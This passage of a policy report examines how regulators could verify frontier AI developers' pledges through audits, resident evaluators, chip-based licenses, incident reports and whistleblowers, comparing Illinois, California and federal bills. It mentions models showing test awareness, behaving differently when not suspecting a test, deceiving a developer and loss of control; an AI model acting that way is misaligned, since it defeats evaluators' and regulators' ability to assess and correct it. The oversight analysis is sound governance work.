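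The strictest response is to refuse approval when nobody can check a vital pledge. This has a clear advantage over the other two because it makes the developer produce the missing evidence. A company that can't sell its model until an outsider can verify a pledge will spend money on ways to verify it. Refusal also avoids setting a condition that no one can enforce.

If regulators applied this rule to every important property, though, they would have to refuse all frontier models, because nobody can currently prove that such a model will never act against its developer's intentions. The demand for safeguards that nobody could bypass would have had the same effect. Such a ban would deprive defenders of useful models along with everyone else. The rule makes sense only for a narrow class of pledges, where a breach could do severe and irreversible harm to outsiders and no other condition would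 limit the harm.

In the sample license, the pledge to protect the weights can be verified because inspectors can check the controls. If a developer won't let inspectors into a site that holds the weights, the regulator should refuse the license. The misuse pledge is harder to verify, but the regulator can limit the damage by approving the model only for vetted security teams and refusing a wider release.

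The license also needs a rule for tests that produce no usable result. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's output so often included statements that it was being tested. Treating a missing result as a pass would benefit developers whose models are too difficult to test, but treating it as a breach would punish a developer that may have done nothing wrong. The fairest rule is probably to leave the developer's standing unchanged but keep the model at its current stage of release until someone can complete the assessment.

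## Auditors, resident evaluators and hardware checks

No regulator is likely to have enough specialists to check every pledge itself, so others have to gather much of the evidence. Most American proposals give that job to outside auditors. Developers could also let outside evaluators work inside the company all year, or run their models on chips that record the computations performed. Incident reports and employees who speak up can supply evidence that scheduled checks would miss.

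| Source of evidence | What it covers | What it can confirm under the sample license | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit | Records, staff and systems during a visit | Whether the test report is complete and every security control was in place at the time | A control that lapses between visits |
| Resident evaluator | Daily work, including on unreleased models | Whether sign-ups stopped once the model passed the capability threshold | Anything staff hide, and how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test |
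| Chip | How much computation ran, and on which program | Whether customers are using the version the regulator tested | Whether that version is safe |
| Incident report | A failure that has already happened | Whether the developer met the 72-hour deadline, if a victim also complains | Failures nobody noticed |
| Whistleblower | What insiders know | Whether managers concealed something | Mistakes nobody inside recognizes |

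None of these can confirm that a model blocks 99% of dangerous requests. For that, the regulator still needs its own secret test.

### What the audit laws and bills require

Illinois based its 2026 law on the same template as California's and New York's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the mandatory outside audit among the law's most notable additions. Other lawmakers and Anthropic have different ideas about how such checks should work.

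| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act (largest developers) | Anthropic's draft bill | California SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Yearly, from 2028 | Continuous, with a report at least every six months | Periodic | No required audit |
| Access | All materials "reasonably necessary"; the developer may restrict notes and copies | Unredacted records, staff and systems, on request | Not reported | Up to the client |
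| Choice and payment | The developer chooses and pays, but the fee can't depend on the result | The developer chooses a licensed verifier; the regulator writes the conflict-of-interest rules | The developer may pay, but not according to the result | The client chooses; auditors must register from 2029 |
| Publication | A summary and redacted report within 30 days | The same, but officials can challenge redactions | Not reported | The auditor reports to the client |
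| Auditor's duty to warn the government | None | Within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk | Within 72 hours of completing an assessment that finds an imminent risk | None stated |

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor decides whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, which expressly include following its own safety framework. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the framework is any good, so a developer that promised only to use expert judgment could pass easily.

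The FRONTIER Act would require both kinds of judgment. Its yearly compliance audit for large developers is nearly identical to Illinois's. Companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier to assess whether their safeguards are adequate. Under the US House text, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree about whether they do.

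The bills also differ in who sees the findings. Under the Illinois act, the developer sends the state a redacted copy of the audit report, although the National Law Review describes the state as receiving full reports. Officials who ask to see the report also get it with redactions. The developer can redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, and must describe and justify each redaction. Even so, a state lawyer can't easily judge whether the redacted text contains protected information or evidence of a violation.

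The FRONTIER Act handles this much better. The verifier would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't delay or soften it. Officials could see the unredacted report and the evidence behind it. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether the plan is good enough. If later events undermined a favorable finding, the verifier would have to report this within a week.

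According to CNA, the 72-hour deadline for telling the government in Anthropic's draft starts when the assessment ends. An evaluator who found a serious danger in the first week of a two-month assessment might have no duty to report it until the two months were up. In the FRONTIER Act, the deadline starts when the verifier reaches its conclusion.

California is building a market for AI audits before requiring any. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) explains that by January 2028 a state agency must set up a process for designating organizations with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The companion law creates a public register of auditors, where anyone can report misconduct, and bars auditors from seeking a job with a client during an audit. An earlier version of the bill would have banned them from taking one for 12 months afterwards, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Miranda Bogen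 of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive she sees the laws as a first step toward a system with more required audits.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

An experiment in India shows what can happen when companies choose and pay their own auditors. The state of Gujarat requires yearly audits of factories with a high potential to pollute. The auditor measures the factory's emissions several times a year and reports the results to the state regulator. At the time of the experiment, each factory hired its own auditor.

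Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They took 473 factories and randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of payment from the factory.
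- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The other factories kept hiring auditors as before. The researchers also rechecked some of those factories to find out how honest their auditors were.

Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. Even if every violation they reported was real, they caught only about one violator in eight. Their readings clustered just below the legal limit, which suggests that many auditors wrote down a number that would pass.

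Under the old system, 29% of readings across the pollutants in the study were false passes, in which the auditor reported a legal level when the true level was illegal. The new rules cut false passes by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the factories with the new rules. The false reports therefore resulted mostly from the incentives, since the same firms could measure pollution properly when they were rewarded for it.

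The factories responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, a modest drop relative to how widely factories differ. Honest reports led to these cuts because the regulator was prepared to act on them. The biggest polluters made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment, for example, might achieve little if nobody rechecked the results. But a related experiment suggests that checking more often is not enough by itself. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same researchers, reports that compliance rose only slightly when Gujarat's regulator doubled its own inspections at randomly chosen factories, partly because the extra visits found fewer extreme polluters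 than the inspections the regulator chose to make. The researchers' model implied that a targeted inspection cut pollution three times as much as a random one.

### Letting developers choose their evaluators

Illinois forbids developers to make an auditor's fee depend on the result, and Anthropic's draft would too. This rules out the most blatant kind of corruption, but it would not have fixed the problem in Gujarat, where a factory could hire a different auditor the next year if it disliked the result. An AI developer could do the same under either set of rules, and because there are so few large developers, losing one client could ruin a small evaluation company.

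The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that competition will make verifiers better because each would build a track record and developers would avoid any that were slow, incompetent or expensive. That is a good reason to expect verifiers to be fast and cheap, but not to expect them to be strict. Gujarat's auditors also had a track record with the factories that hired them. Competition helps the public only if the regulator, who wants accurate reports, chooses the verifiers or can punish them for bad reports.

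The FRONTIER Act gives the regulator some of this power. Commerce would license verifiers and would have to revoke a verifier's license if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards. The verifier could keep its license if it had spotted the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make, which gives it a reason to report problems in writing. The department could also order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated measurements.

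However, a verifier that approved a dangerous model might keep its license for years before anything went wrong. The bill would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes unless they had committed willful misconduct. That protection may be necessary, because few companies would risk a claim for billions of dollars in return for an audit fee. But it makes the threat of losing a license more important, and Commerce might hesitate to revoke one if only two or three verifiers existed.

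A licensing law should copy the Gujarat audit experiment more closely. Developers would pay into a fund, and the regulator would assign evaluators to developers and pay them fixed rates from the fund. A second team would repeat perhaps a fifth of the checks without warning. A developer could reject an evaluator that works for a competitor, but would have to give its reasons. Under the sample license, the regulator would assign the assessor who certifies the security of the model's weights.

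Paying evaluators for accuracy would work best for pledges about internal processes. Two inspectors who check whether a site has a required lock or access log should get similar results, as should two engineers who measure the same chimney. But two teams that test a model's capabilities may get very different answers even if both are honest. METR got very different answers itself when it scored the same model in three ways. Paying evaluators to agree on such questions could encourage them all to use the same poor test. The regulator should therefore pay for accuracy only where someone can establish the right answer, and otherwise require evaluators to publish their methods.

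### Resident evaluators

An audit is a poor way to catch a problem that comes and goes. Suppose a developer switches off a security control for 60 days. An inspector who makes one surprise visit a year, and can only see the controls in place that day, has about a 16% chance of catching it. Good logs improve the odds, but the inspector has to rely on the developer to keep them.

A resident evaluator is an outsider who works inside the company for months at a time. This person could watch engineers set up a dangerous test, see how the company uses unreleased models, and ask why a safety team's objection disappeared from the final report. Resident evaluators are best suited to checking the fifth condition in the sample license, because they can see whether the company stops adding users when the model passes the threshold, instead of reconstructing the decision a year later. Until the model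 passes the threshold, they can check only the company's preparations.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded outside evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to accepting them. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised that his company would accept them too. The White House accord, which both companies then signed, doesn't say that the outside evaluator should work inside the company.

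It is unclear how far either company had carried out its promise by early December. None of the state laws described here required a developer to host resident evaluators, so the companies could still end or narrow the arrangement. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to requiring them, because its licensed verifiers would monitor the largest developers continuously and have access to their staff and systems, though they would not necessarily work on site.

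Other industries have long used resident inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two inspectors at each nuclear power plant and limits how long they can stay at one plant, so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect. Because the inspectors work for the government, a plant's owner can't remove them for asking difficult questions.

Evaluators who work inside a company may become reluctant to challenge it. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had teams of examiners inside the largest banks before the 2008 financial crisis. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor whom the New York Fed had asked to review its failures, found that supervisors had been too deferential to the banks and that the New York Fed's own staff were afraid to speak up. Examiners who depend on a company's employees for information every day have good reasons to stay on friendly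 terms with them, and an AI evaluator who hopes for a job at the developer has an additional reason.

A useful promise would therefore specify who selects the resident evaluators, who pays them, and which meetings and systems they can access. It would also let them report to the regulator without the developer's permission, and require the developer to give the regulator a reason for removing them. Without these terms, a developer could appoint distinguished outsiders but keep them away from the project that mattered most.

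Resident evaluators still can't solve the problem of test awareness, but they can watch how a model behaves in everyday work, which is better evidence than test scores alone.

### Licenses built into chips

Training and running frontier models takes huge numbers of specialized chips, so a government could enforce a license through the hardware. A chip would need permission to keep working, much as some software stops when a subscription ends. The process might go like this:

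1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique identity and a copy of the regulator's public key. The key lets the chip recognize the regulator's digital signature but not forge it.
2. The chip generates a random number, and the data center sends that number to the regulator with the chip's identity.
3. If the developer is in good standing, the regulator signs a license containing both numbers and an expiry date or a maximum amount of computation.
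4. The chip checks the signature and runs normally until the license expires. It then slows down or stops unless it has a new one.

The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old license. A limit on computation may be more secure than an expiration date, because someone might tamper with the chip's clock.

To revoke the license, the regulator would stop signing new ones. It wouldn't need to enter the building or rely on the developer to switch anything off. If licenses last 30 days and chips renew at different times, the average chip would stop after 15 days, which is fast for an ordinary sanction but far too slow for an emergency. Daily licenses would work faster, but a fault in the regulator's own computers could then shut down a country's data centers within hours.

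The sanction is also blunt, because the license belongs to the chip. A data center may run dozens of models for thousands of customers, including hospitals, so refusing to renew its license would hurt many people uninvolved in the breach. The regulator could reduce the damage by licensing particular models. Chips can calculate a *hash*, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model's weights, and could refuse to run a model whose hash isn't on an approved list. But developers update their models often, so the list would have to change constantly, and a determined developer might disguise a forbidden model as ordinary software.

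Hashes may be more useful as evidence that a developer is selling customers the same model it showed inspectors. If the inspectors record the hash of the model they test, a secure chip can later sign a statement that it is running a model with the same hash. The statement should also cover the classifiers and other software around the model, because a developer could remove a safeguard without changing the weights.

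Chips could also help verify claims about training. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of a model's weights during training. The developer would keep a detailed record of the training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to check whether the fingerprints matched. This could show how much computation went into a model and expose a false account of the training data.

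Evading the system on a large scale would take a lot of hardware. A chip capable of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of capacity, would perform about 10^21 operations in 30 days. A training run of 10^26 operations would need about 96,000 such chips for that long. It would be hard to hide that many unlicensed chips, though a developer could use fewer of them for longer, or train a smaller model that is still dangerous.

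Hardware checks can support a developer's pledges about which model it runs and how much computation it uses, but not its pledge to block dangerous requests, because they don't show how the model behaves. A chip can confirm that certain weights performed a certain number of calculations, but the measurements would be much the same for a polite refusal and a working cyberattack.

Aarne, Fist and Withers (2024), in *Secure, Governable Chips*, found that many of the features needed for hardware checks were already common in chips from companies such as Nvidia, Intel and Apple. Nvidia's recent data-center chips, for example, can prove to a remote user that they are running approved internal software. These features are hard to protect from an owner with physical access to the chip and plenty of time.

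Past attempts are not encouraging. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast one of its graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally released software that removed the limit. In 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from the protected areas of modern server processors. With those keys, they could fake the proofs that are supposed to show a machine is secure. The attack required physical access to the machine, which a developer has in its own data centers.

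Nvidia has also argued that a remote off switch would help hackers and hostile governments. This is a serious objection to licenses that can stop a chip, because whoever stole the regulator's signing key could control a large part of the world's AI computing, but it is much weaker against chips that only report which model is running. A new requirement of either kind would apply only to new chips, so the large existing stock would remain outside the system for years.

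Regulators should therefore not rely on chip licenses to enforce a pledge any time soon. Signed statements about which model is running could be useful sooner, especially in American data centers where inspectors can check for tampering. A foreign operator that never lets inspectors in is a much harder case.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Every check described so far depends on someone deciding where to look. An incident can expose a failure that nobody thought to check for. Incidents also happen in the real world, where a model has fewer cues that suggest a test.

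The value of incident reports depends heavily on what counts as an incident. In Illinois, theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A developer whose weights were copied would not have to tell the state until someone was hurt, when it would be too late to get the weights back. The July attack on Hugging Face might not count unless the models had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act covers any unauthorized access to weights and any loss of control, which makes it much closer to the sample license.

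Both would also let members of the public report incidents. This matters because a victim may notice a break-in before the developer does, or may be more willing to talk about it. If a hospital reports an attack and the developer says nothing for a week, logs showing that the developer knew would give the regulator good evidence of a broken reporting pledge.

Neither would add much to a public compliance record. Illinois exempts incident reports from its freedom of information law and will publish only anonymous, combined information, starting in 2029. Secrecy makes sense while attackers can still exploit a flaw, but there is little reason to hide the developer's name once the flaw is fixed.

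Employees can reveal what a developer has deliberately hidden. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies. Employees brought 17% of them to light, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission. These figures cover only detected frauds, and auditors may have prevented others. Still, they are a reason not to rely on a yearly audit.

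Even a small chance of a whistleblower can change a developer's incentives. In the earlier example, the detection rate had to exceed about 7.4% to deter a breach. If the regulator detects only one breach in twenty but an employee would independently report one in ten, the combined rate is 14.5%, almost twice what is needed.

The Illinois General Assembly's text protects employees who report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, to state or federal authorities. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation. Directors and officers see the complaints at least once a quarter, except for anyone accused in a complaint.

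These protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents. They leave out contractors, visiting evaluators and employees in other roles, such as a salesperson who notices that the company is still adding users after the model passed its threshold. The state's general whistleblower law may protect some of these people, but a licensing law should cover them all directly, because people who see a company break a pledge won't always work on safety.

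The regulator should also consider paying whistleblowers. In the study by Dyck and colleagues, employees revealed 41% of frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. People who expose health care fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money it recovers. Health care differs in other ways too, but someone who could lose a career worth millions of dollars may need more than a promise of legal protection. Rewards could encourage weak or malicious accusations. The regulator can limit this risk by paying only when it confirms a breach, and by treating a complaint as a reason to investigate rather than as proof.

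### Secrets, security and the supply of evaluators

Developers have good reasons to be careful about which evaluators they let in. An evaluator with a copy of a model's weights is another target for thieves, and one who works for several developers could carry ideas between them. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that some in the industry objected to the audit and data-sharing duties in an earlier draft of the federal bill.

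Most evaluators can run their tests on the developer's own servers, read sensitive records in a secure room and leave with only their findings. Illinois lets developers insist on this, but also lets them restrict note-taking, which could make it hard for an auditor to support a finding later. A better rule would let the auditor take notes that stay in a sealed file on the premises, where the regulator can read them. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers' security rules for licensed verifiers must be narrowly tailored, and the verifier's report must describe any material limits on its access, so readers of a favorable report could see what the verifier wasn't allowed to examine.

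The shortage of qualified people is harder to fix. Random assignment worked in Gujarat because there were enough auditors to choose from. With three qualified evaluators and six developers, each evaluator would see every developer regularly, and a dispute with one could leave the regulator with nobody suitable to send. The best candidates have also often worked at a developer recently, have friends there or own its shares, so a strict independence rule would exclude many of the people who know what to look for.

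The FRONTIER Act would have a government watchdog report every year on how many licensed verifiers there are and how independent they are, but it would do little to create more of them. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the June draft included $300 million over three years for the Commerce Department's testing center. The FRONTIER Act instead relies on a new under secretary, and the critique *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* predicts that the office will be unprepared and underpowered. A weak office could license bad verifiers simply because the law requires developers to hire one.

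A regulator with few evaluators should assign them to the checks where a mistake would be hardest to reverse, such as those on weight security and the control of agents. Ordinary auditors can check whether a report has all the required headings. The regulator could also hire specialists from universities and security companies for short assignments, pay them well from developers' fees, and bar them for a year afterwards from working for the developers they examined. Until it has enough evaluators, it can license fewer models for wide release, which would give developers who want faster approval a reason to help pay for training more.
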